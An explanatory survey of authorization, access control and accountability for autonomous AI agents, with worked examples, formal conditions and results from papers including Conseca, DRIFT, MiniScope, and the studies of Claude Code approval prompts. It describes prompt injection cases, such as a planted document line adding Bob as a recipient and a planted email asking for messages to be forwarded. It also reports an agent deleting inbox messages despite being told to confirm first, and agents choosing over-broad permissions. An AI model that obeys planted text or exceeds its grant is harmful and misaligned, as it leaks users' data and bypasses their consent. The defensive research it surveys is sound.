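# Authorization, accountability and access control for autonomous AI agents

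## The three problems and how they differ

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools or services, with limited human supervision. People use agents to search company files, write and run code, book travel and send mail. Much of this work requires using somebody's login, payment card or confidential records. Giving an agent that access raises three problems. Authorization is deciding what the agent may do. Access control is stopping it from doing anything else. Accountability is finding out which agent took an action that caused trouble, and on whose authority, and making someone answer for it.

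Computer security has dealt with all three problems for decades, for human users and ordinary programs. Agents raise them again because of how an agent chooses its actions.

### From a goal to actions

An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, so someone who lets a calendar application read her calendar can predict fairly well what it will do with that permission. With an agent, the user supplies a goal, and the agent chooses operations as it runs and changes its plan as results come in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which the system takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. One task may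 take several cycles. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that agents working from broad instructions can try several unpredictable routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and send the approved summary only to Alice, a contact at a partner organization (adapted from Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). To carry out this one-sentence instruction, the assistant has to find the records, analyse them, write a draft, get it reviewed and send the result, and it has choices at nearly every step. It can process the records on the company's own machines or upload them to a hosted analysis service, where another company would hold them. If it hands the review to a second agent, that agent sees the draft. The final message carries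 information outside the organization.

The user mentioned neither an upload nor a second agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it, and that a finished report does not prove that the assistant stayed within its authority while producing it.

### The terms

A *principal* is a person, organization, agent or service that can hold authority or count as having acted. In the report task, the user, the user's employer, the assistant, the reviewing agent and the mail service are all principals.

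*Authentication* establishes which principal is making a request. The mail service authenticates the assistant by verifying that the assistant made the request. This check does not determine what the assistant may send.

*Authorization* determines which actions a principal may take, on which resources and under which conditions. A *grant* is the part of the user's authority that the assistant receives for the task, together with its conditions. Organizational policy limits the grant, so a user cannot give the assistant access that the employer withholds. An *approval*, such as a reviewer's sign-off on the summary, is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive action or to a wider grant.

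*Access control* consists of the checks that allow or block each action at runtime according to what someone has authorized. Zhou and Zhang use "agent access control" for the whole process, including writing policies and delegating authority. The narrower sense is useful because it separates the decision about what to authorize from the check that enforces it.

*Accountability* is the ability to trace an action to the agent that took it and the principal that authorized it, and to hold someone responsible for it. A good record is enough to trace the action, but holding someone responsible also requires rules about who is responsible.

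A user can authorize an agent to spend up to a limit without any access control to enforce that limit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider a user who gives an agent credit card details in its prompt and tells it to keep to a budget. The user has decided what the agent may spend, but only the model's reliability keeps the agent within the budget, and the model may make mistakes or be compromised by an attack. They prefer that a booking service store the card and enforce an explicit limit. They also observe that the booking service never receives a limit written in the prompt, so it cannot help enforce it.

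### The three side by side

| | Authorization | Access control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What may this agent do, with what, and under which conditions? | Does this particular action fall within what someone authorized? | Which agent acted, on whose authority, and who answers for it? |
| When it needs an answer | Before the action | During the action, before it takes effect | After the action, from records made while it happened |
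| Who can answer | The user, within limits that the organization and the owners of the resources set | The software or service that receives the request and can refuse it | Investigators with trustworthy records; for responsibility, the organization, a regulator or a court |
| What counts as failure | The permission differs from what the user meant or had the right to give | A forbidden action goes through, or a permitted one does not | Nobody can trace the action to an agent and an authorizing principal, or nobody has to answer |
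| In the report task | The grant covers recipients other than Alice | The mail service sends the summary to Bob although the grant names only Alice | The summary reaches Bob and nobody can establish who allowed it |

The timings are a simplification. A grant can lapse or change halfway through a task, so authorization is not over once the work begins.

Much of the practical difficulty comes from the differences in the row on who can answer. The user knows what the instruction meant but is usually absent when the assistant's request reaches the mail service. At that point, the mail service has only the information in the request and the assistant's credentials. An investigator arrives later and has whatever the system recorded. What one of them knows reaches the others only if someone designs the system to pass it on.

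Authentication has no column of its own because all three problems depend on it. NIST says accountability depends on verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. People who lend an agent their own password weaken the identity check. The service can still enforce the person's permissions, but its records no longer distinguish the person from the agent.

### Solving one without the others

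Zhou and Zhang use a case in which a permission is correct but nothing enforces it. The user's decision reaches the system intact, and a structured policy allows the assistant only to send the approved summary to Alice. The system then issues the assistant a credential for the mail service, but this credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the credential is genuine, but it would also deliver a message to Bob because it never receives the policy that limits recipients.

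They state formally what has gone missing. Let $P$ be the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ the effects that those controls allow. Let $\alpha$ be a mapping that restates each effect in the policy's own vocabulary: this content, to this recipient. Enforcement preserves the policy when

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

where $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects that the policy permits. A message to Bob lies outside that set, so a system that allows one violates the condition even though the credential is valid. A system that blocks everything satisfies the condition, at the price of doing no work.

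The condition takes $P$ as given, and $P$ may be wrong. Suppose whoever drafted the policy took "Alice at the partner organization" to mean the whole organization, and permitted mail to any address there. Even if the mail service enforces this policy perfectly and refuses mail to all other addresses, it will let the assistant send the summary to Bob, who works in the same office as Alice. Better checks would not help, because a check only compares a request with the policy, and here the policy doesn't match what the user intended. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat capturing what the user permits and enforcing it as separate obligations.

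A complete log of an action that no one authorized is a different kind of partial success. Suppose the assistant reads a document containing a line that asks for a copy to go to Bob, and sends him one. The log is accurate and unaltered, and it includes the document, the assistant's identity, the time, the recipient and the full text of the message. An investigator can reconstruct the event and find that no one with authority over the records approved Bob as a recipient. The log is useful because the company now knows what leaked and through which agent. But Bob still has the summary, and the company cannot tell from the log whether the user, the employer or the agent's developer should be held responsible for the leak.

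Sometimes only the records fail. If the assistant logs in as the user and sends the right summary to Alice, the permission was correct and the check worked, but the log shows the user sending a message that the user may never have seen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls enforcement without attribution "incomplete governance" and finds that existing systems treat enforcement and human-attributable audit as separate concerns. A company that has bought a product for one therefore has reason to ask how the other is handled.

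### Where the grouping comes from

The abstract of the January 2025 paper by South and colleagues opens with the "urgent challenges" that agents create "around authorization, accountability, and access control in digital spaces". *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, describes the same challenges "in task delegation". Both papers propose to address them by extending the login and permission protocols that websites already use, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the necessary permissions.

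The January paper then defines a slightly different set of concepts: authentication, authorization and *auditability*. Auditability here means that all parties can inspect claims, credentials and attributes and verify that they remain unaltered. This is narrower than accountability in the sense above. An unaltered credential helps to show who authorized an action, but a party can pass every such inspection and still owe nobody an explanation or a remedy. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a companion framework that also takes the wider view of accountability. Auditability is one of the framework's four constraints, along with traceability, controllability and recovery, and accountability is treated as a constraint on how the system works rather than as reporting added on top.

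There is no standard way to draw these boundaries. Controllability in that framework overlaps with what others would call access control. Booth and colleagues ask industry separately about identification, authentication, authorization, and auditing with non-repudiation (meaning a party cannot credibly deny an action afterwards). *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists delegation, a faithful record of events and sensitivity to context as distinct requirements. But every list separates permission from evidence, which is the most important distinction here.

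### Why agents strain the older methods

How much of this is new is debatable. Fisher and Galluzzo say that many of the challenges they discuss, such as shared passwords and overly broad access, have troubled identity management for decades, and that organizations should start from existing standards. Zhou and Zhang emphasize what has changed. In a conventional distributed system, they argue, code fixes which component calls which, and control logic is kept separate from untrusted data. An agent instead assembles its sequence of actions at runtime, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. The two positions are compatible, because a company that gives its agents shared passwords can fix that with established methods and still face the difficulties Zhou and Zhang describe.

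One problem is that the plan is incomplete when the user hands over authority. The assistant may not know which records contain the figures it needs, or that it needs another tool, until it has opened some of them. A narrow grant of permissions can stop the work, while a wide one covers actions that nobody considered. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires, when the required actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment. Zhou and Zhang connect this problem to an older difficulty in software engineering that David Harel and Assaf Marron have examined: people often struggle to describe the behaviour they want before a system has begun to interact with its environment.

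Information that an agent finds while working creates a different problem, because it can influence the agent's decisions without carrying any authority. If a user asks an agent to send a summary to Alice, the agent might find her address in a trusted company directory and also retrieve a document that contains a request to send a copy to Bob. Both reach the model as text, and both are relevant to where the summary should go. The directory entry helps the agent carry out the user's choice, but the request would add a recipient, which a retrieved document has no authority to do. When an agent follows such text as if it came from the user, security researchers call it *prompt injection*.

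Zhou and Zhang want systems to track where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may influence. Restricting the form of the input is not enough. In their example, a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft has approval for external release. That one word can send confidential data out of the company, so whoever gives it still needs the authority to approve the release. NIST took a related position in ten design tenets of October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

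The remaining difficulty is timing, because a check on the first call alone misses problems that arise later. The reviewing agent can keep working after the assistant has changed its plan. A stored copy of the records can outlast the assistant's right to read the originals. The reviewer can withdraw approval while the message to Alice is still in a queue. If the mail service fails to acknowledge the message, the assistant cannot tell whether the summary was sent, and trying again may send it twice.

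Engineers of distributed systems have long handled repeated requests, usually by attaching a fixed identifier to each operation so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Zhou and Zhang object that this assumes the retry is the same request. After a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, change the message, split it in two or switch to a different tool, and its second attempt then no longer carries the identifier that would mark it as a repeat.

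## Turning an instruction into permissions

"Send Alice the report" is enough instruction for a colleague, but software needs more detail. A record store works with folders and read rights, and a mail service works with addresses and attachments. Neither defines "the report", so someone has to restate the sentence as permissions before any service can check what the assistant does.

For the report task, a careful restatement might look like this:

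| Step | Permission | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the figures | Read files in the approved records folder | Expires when the report is finished |
| Analyse them | Run the analysis program on company machines | No network access |
| Write the draft | Create and edit files in one working folder | None |
| Get it reviewed | Share the draft with the reviewing agent | The reviewing agent may read it but not forward it |
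| Deliver it | Send one message to Alice's address in the company directory | The attachment is the version that the reviewer approved |

The user mentioned only the records, the summary and Alice, so the rest of the table is interpretation. Looser permissions, allowing the assistant to read all of the user's files and send any mail, would also get the report to Alice.

Least privilege favours the table, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places where a system can apply that principle: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the tool receives, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a second agent gets. The restriction to Alice applies to the arguments, because the mail tool takes the recipient as an argument.

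Common permission systems often restrict which operations an application can perform but not the arguments it can use, such as the recipient of an email. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another service without sharing the password. It expresses permissions as scopes, such as "read contacts" or "send mail". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope names a type of operation but omits the details implied by the user's task. For example, an application with a scope for sending mail can email Bob even if the user only asked it to email Alice.

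### Tasks and resources

South and colleagues distinguish two ways to limit an agent. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows the agent may carry out, from "draft a financial report" down to "create a new database entry". Resource scoping specifies which information, tools and services it may use or change.

Resources are easier to list than operations because they exist before the task begins. A folder has a name and a location, an administrator can group it with similar folders, and an operating system can make it read-only whatever the agent's task is. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the operations that make up "draft a financial report". *Overlaying Governance* calls a full list of allowed operations infeasible for agents and proposes limiting resources instead, reusing the organization's existing access rules. An employee's assistant could then inherit the employee's rights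 to documents. Those rights alone are too broad for the report task, since the employee can presumably open many files unrelated to the report. The framework therefore adds narrower limits, such as letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

South and colleagues recommend resource limits as the foundation, partly because they restrict tasks indirectly. An agent that cannot reach a payment service cannot buy anything, even if it misreads its instructions. But a list of resources does not distinguish between two uses of the same resource. The assistant needs both the records and the mail service, and a grant that only lists both would let it mail the raw records to Bob. The grant also needs conditions, based on the task, on what the assistant may send and to whom.

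### Who writes the rules

Traditionally, a specialist writes the permissions in a policy language. XACML, for example, is an XML-based language for stating and evaluating access rules, and ODRL describes permitted uses of digital content. Ordinary software evaluates such rules, so the same request gets the same answer each time and an auditor can see why. South and colleagues note that these languages suit open-ended tasks poorly, that the policies grow long, and that a policy written for one system often needs rewriting for another. Writing policies also takes expertise that most people who use an assistant do not have.

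The opposite approach leaves the rules in the user's own words and relies on a model to apply them. A user might write that the agent may summarize public documents but must not reveal confidential metrics. Anyone can write a rule like that, and it can express nuances that a formal language handles badly. But "confidential metrics" has no fixed boundary, so the model may interpret it differently on different days. Two such rules can also conflict without anyone noticing, and an attacker who can influence what the model reads may also influence how it interprets the rules. South and colleagues conclude that natural-language rules are not reliable enough to use on their own.

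The paper's own proposal is a hybrid in which a model drafts structured rules and a person reviews them. For example, a user wants an agent to read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but to stay out of the financial folders. The model turns this into a policy, written either in a general language such as XACML or in the system's own language. The policy allows access to the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user checks the draft, corrects it if necessary and finalizes it. Ordinary software then applies the rules without involving the model.

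The word "about" could lead the model to grant the wrong permissions. If the model selects directories by name, it misses a folder of client notes that is about projectAlpha but not named after it, and the agent cannot continue. If it selects by content, it may include a board paper that mentions the project once. The word "financial" causes a similar problem, because a budget spreadsheet may sit in an ordinary planning folder. If financials2023 is inside the projectAlpha directory, both rules apply to it, so the policy has to specify that the denial takes precedence.

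A policy can also become wrong after it is written. Suppose the policy allows everything under projectAlpha except financials2023, and somebody later creates financials2024 beside it. The agent can now read the new folder, although the user's sentence plainly excluded it. South and colleagues call this kind of problem contextual drift.

A user reviewing the draft is more likely to notice an obviously overbroad path than an omission. The line denying financials2023 looks like exactly what the user asked for, and only someone who remembers the budget spreadsheet would notice that it is missing. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may overlook subtle errors and that longer policies are harder to review. They also warn that an attacker could use prompt injection against the translating model to obtain a broader policy. They left measuring translation errors to future work, so they report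 no error rate for the hybrid.

Translating the instruction into a written policy still has an advantage over letting a model interpret the rule at every request, because the ambiguity is settled once, while the user is present, and any mistake stays in the policy text, where somebody can later find and fix it.

### Policies derived from the task

Few users would review a new policy for every task, so several research systems have a model generate each one. These systems differ mainly in what the model may see as it writes the policy.

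*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a prototype called Conseca, in which one model writes the policy and another plans the work. The policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name, the email addresses on the system and folder names. It does not receive the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then compares every proposed action with the rules, and if it blocks an action, the planner receives the reason and can try something else.

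In one Conseca example, a user named Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deletion. It allows sending if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains the word "urgent". The stated reason for the recipient rule is that the recipient must be one of the listed work users, but the rule accepts any address at work.com, even an unlisted one. The subject rule is too strict, since it would block a reply with the subject "Server down". The example shows why Conseca relies on experts to check that rules match their stated reasons.

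Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the planner. Across five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that blocked every change, because every task required a change. To test security, they planted an email asking that messages about urgent vulnerabilities be forwarded to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

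So Conseca reduced the number of completed tasks by about two in 20, roughly the same as the much weaker rule against deletion. The security evidence is more limited because it comes from one planted message. The design also has trouble with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the right permissions depend on an email that the policy-writing model is not supposed to read.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca undermines its guarantee by assuming that the policy-writing model is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian do list that model among the components they trust. They guarantee only that no action falls outside the policy, not that the policy matches what the user wanted.

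A policy written before the work starts can also be too rigid. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this hurts performance. Its system first has a model read only the user's request and write the shortest sequence of tool calls that should satisfy it, with a checklist of the arguments each call should have. The checklist matters because an attack may use the right tool for the wrong purpose. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a planted instruction to book one from London to New York calls the same booking function, and only the arguments differ.

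When the agent departs from the sequence, a second model classifies the new call. DRIFT allows calls that only read data. For calls that change data or affect third parties, such as sending an email, the model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, DRIFT prompts the user, which counted as a refusal in the experiments. Another component removes text that conflicts with the user's request from tool results.

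Li and colleagues ran the system on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and 629 tests with planted instructions. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They added the components one at a time:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
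| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with planted text removed | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced task completion by about 20 percentage points. Letting the plan change recovered three quarters of that loss but raised the share of attacks that succeeded from about 2% to about 5%. The loss from a fixed plan was concentrated in longer tasks. Fixed and changing plans did about equally well on tasks with one or two tool calls, but the fixed plan's task success rate fell sharply from three calls onward.

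DRIFT's general permission to read would be wrong for the report task, because the user limited the assistant to approved records and DRIFT would let it open unapproved ones as well. No data would have left the company at that point, but figures from those files could end up in a summary that the assistant is allowed to send to Alice.

The two systems' results are hard to compare because the tasks, attacks and models all differ. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria and proposes measuring wrongly blocked actions, user effort and delay as well as prevented attacks. Both models are also old, so the gaps between configurations deserve more weight than the absolute scores. A better agent might find ways around a rigid policy that stopped GPT-4o-mini, or it might attempt longer tasks, where rigid policies do worse. Results on AgentDyn,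 a harder benchmark of open-ended tasks, give some reason to expect the second. Every defence that Li and colleagues tried there did poorly, and CaMeL, which fixes the whole flow of steps and data before the agent starts, completed no tasks.

### Permissions fitted to a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional program, not the model, to decide which permissions an agent needs. The untrusted agent submits a plan, and the program works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The program groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that authorize them and treats a scope as more sensitive if it covers more tools. It then finds the smallest set by integer linear programming, a standard kind of optimization with yes-or-no choices. MiniScope starts with no permissions, asks the user to approve any that are missing, and keeps the user's login credentials from the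 agent.

Zhu and colleagues used synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, to compare their solver with having a model choose the permissions. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%, at an extra cost of about six cents per request. The solver also found six real connectors, the ready-made links between assistants and services, that held more permission than they needed. MiniScope added at most 7% to running time.

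MiniScope can only be as precise as the scopes it works with. Zhu and colleagues state that it does not directly stop an agent from making extra calls within a scope the user has already approved. If Gmail's scope for sending is the narrowest one available, the solver will correctly select it, and the assistant can then write to Bob.

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, derives permissions from fragments of the user's request. Each permission covers a specific operation, including its arguments. According to the paper, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call on AgentDojo and on a separate agent deployment. These results don't show how it handles vague requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that dividing a request into fragments can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

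Even the phrase "smallest set of permissions" turns out to be less definite than it sounds. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish which permissions authorize which operations. Let $T$ be the operations that a task needs and $\mathrm{ops}(F)$ all the operations that a grant $F$ allows. The grant is sufficient when

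$$T \subseteq \mathrm{ops}(F)$$

and it is minimal when no other sufficient grant allows only a part of what $F$ allows. A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something that the others do not. Xu found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks based on Google's resources.

For example, either of two permissions is enough to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One covers 286 operations, of which 144 change something. The other covers 565 operations across far more services, but only 61 change anything. The first is the better choice for limiting exposure, and the second for limiting damage. Xu generated the tasks from the tables' own groupings, so the percentages describe the catalogues of permissions, not the requests agents make in practice.

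Xu then gave six frontier models a list of sufficient grants and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Yet in 22.1% they chose a grant that another option equalled or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk (operations allowed, changes allowed, services reached and administrative access). By contrast, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents frequently select more powerful tools than they need. Both findings can hold because Xu's models were shown every sufficient option, while an agent at work has to think of the narrower tool itself. When there are several minimal grants, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, since the choice depends on which risk that person would rather accept.

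### Choosing the plan

MiniScope and similar tools start from a plan the agent has already made. Zhou and Zhang argue that the choice of plan may be the most important decision, because different plans for the same goal can need very different permissions.

The assistant can choose between the company's own machines and the hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans produce a report of the required quality, but the hosted plan also uses a broader dataset than the approved records. A solver given the hosted plan could not remove any permissions, because the plan needs both the broader dataset and the upload. The result would be least privilege for that plan, even though the user's task never required another company to hold the data.

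Zhou and Zhang state the alternative as a condition on the plan. Let $g$ be the goal, $q$ the quality that the result must reach, and $\Pi_q(g)$ the set of plans that reach it. Let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that a plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

If $G$ is the table at the start of this section, it contains everything the local plan requires. The hosted plan requires access to the broader dataset and permission to send data to the analysis service, neither of which is in $G$, so the agent should discard it and use the local plan. If several plans satisfy the condition, Zhou and Zhang would compare them by access, disclosure, running cost and user effort. If none does, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the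 user to clarify.

The condition depends heavily on $q$. Suppose the local program can produce totals but not the hosted service's forecast. The local plan drops out of $\Pi_q(g)$, giving the agent a case for the upload, only if the report needs a forecast. An agent that sets its own quality standard can therefore justify more access by setting a higher one. This is a reason to have the user set the standard, or at least to show the user the rejected plan.

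If the user grants every permission, $G$ rules out no plan, and the upload is an option again. Even when the agent chooses a plan that needs few permissions, the unused ones remain in $G$, and a planted instruction could still exploit them. Plan selection and trimming like MiniScope's therefore complement each other. The agent first finds a plan that needs few permissions, and the system then reduces the grant to the ones that plan uses.

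Sometimes no plan is clearly best. One may need sensitive files on the user's own machine, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans together with their trade-offs. Their suggestion resembles Xu's recommendation about minimal grants but applies one step earlier in the process.

### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

All of this assumes that someone can work out $A(\pi)$ before the agent starts. That looks doubtful for open-ended work, where the plan is incomplete at the start. The results above support this objection, because fixed plans failed on longer tasks in AgentDojo and CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. One might conclude that an agent needs either broad permissions from the start or much more predictable work.

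Zhou and Zhang respond by proposing to authorize the work in stages, because choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The user, or a standing policy, first allows limited exploration. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan within the current grant. If it finds none, it separately requests the specific permissions it lacks. In the report task, the first stage might let the assistant list the files in the records folder and read their headings, but not send anything. If it found that the sales figures were in a neighbouring folder, it would ask to read that folder and explain why, so that the user could judge the request.

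Zhou and Zhang propose this as a direction for research and do not report a test of it. DRIFT is fairly close to their proposal. It lets the agent read freely and scrutinizes departures from the plan that have consequences, and it recovered most of the work that a fixed plan had lost. Xu's simulation of 23,448 workflows, each within a single Google service, offers some evidence on whether permissions requested one at a time add up to too much. A selector that always took the narrowest permission for the next step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. This supports the advice in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary. However, Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained, and Xu could not run the same simulation on Microsoft's.

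With staging, an agent does not need broad permissions from the start, but its exploration can still do harm. File names alone can be confidential, and if the model runs on another company's servers, reading a record discloses it to that company. Exploration can also turn up things that no grant covers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that when a permitted call returns a new resource or principal, the system should decide separately whether to admit it. For instance, if the assistant runs an approved charting tool and gets back a link to a new shared folder, permission to run the tool does not determine who may use the folder.

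Asking for confirmation also interrupts the user. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed the user's confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request, which would interrupt the user less often.

The hardest cases arise when the material an agent reads influences what it asks for next. If one of the records includes the line "Bob also needs a copy", the assistant may follow the staged procedure exactly and submit a specific request to add Bob as a recipient. The request is outside the grant, so the system stops and refers it to the user. Whether Bob gets the summary then depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

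## Asking a person to approve

The user sees the request to add Bob as a prompt with two buttons, "allow" and "deny". Clicking "allow" widens the grant so that the assistant may send the summary to Bob, and creates evidence that the user agreed. If she clicks "allow" without reading, authorization and accountability both fail. The summary leaves the company, and an investigator who asks who authorized it finds a genuine approval from someone entitled to give it.

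### What one click covers

Systems differ in when they ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks in its manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. According to OpenAI's documentation, it asks for approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox. Merely telling the model to ask first has the same weakness as writing a budget in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

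A person asked to approve an action may not see enough to decide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clear out old build files and recompile a program. Each project has its own script that defines what "clean" does, so the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. Even a careful reader cannot tell from the command alone which will happen.

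An approval can cover a single action, the rest of a session or a whole class of actions. Zhou and Zhang describe a narrow version called SUDP, which ties the approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. Broad approvals are common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow every command and another 43% for rules that allow an entire programming language, such as Python. Language-wide rules are almost as broad as rules that allow every command, since an agent can write almost any action as a Python program.

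If the user responds to the Bob prompt by telling the mail tool to stop asking, she approves every later recipient in advance. Any record will show that she made the rule, but not that she considered those people. Often there is no record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents do.

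### Consent fatigue

In the August 2026 NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that an agent that asks for approval too often conditions people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. They compare this to an attack on two-step logins in which criminals send repeated login notifications until the victim blindly accepts one. Reflexive approval is poor evidence that the person agreed to anything, so it undermines the accountability that asking was meant to support.

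Anthropic's two articles report that users accept 93% and, more recently, 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Those rates are consistent with the argument but do not prove it, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless actions that a careful reviewer would also have accepted.

For more direct evidence, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, the decline within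 sessions is what one would expect from consent fatigue.

A small illustrative calculation shows what such rates could mean over a longer period. Suppose an agent makes $N = 1{,}000$ requests, a share $p = 1\%$ of them are harmful, and the reviewer blocks a share $d$ of the harmful ones and none of the others. The expected number of harmful requests that pass is

$$N p\,(1 - d)$$

With $d = 13.6\%$, about 8.6 of the ten harmful requests pass, and with $d = 5\%$, 9.5 do. A reviewer who catches 90% lets one through on average. If the catches are independent, the chance that at least one harmful request passes is still $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests and someone who never reads them would approve 100%, so a company that monitors only the approval rate could hardly tell the two apart.

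Developers who are careful in other ways don't seem to review approval requests much more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without close review.

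People also read some types of request more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access. That is sensible for a programmer worried about damage to her machine, but less so in the report task, where the user also limited what the assistant may read.

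### Asking less often

One remedy is for the user to approve a bounded plan before the work starts. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. In the report task, the user could approve reading the records, the review and one message to Alice, all at once. A later request to add Bob would be the only other prompt she sees, so she would be less likely to miss it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although a user may also reject a safe plan because she wants a better one.

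DRIFT's results showed that rigid plans do badly on longer tasks, so some later questions are hard to avoid. People may not mind them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end.

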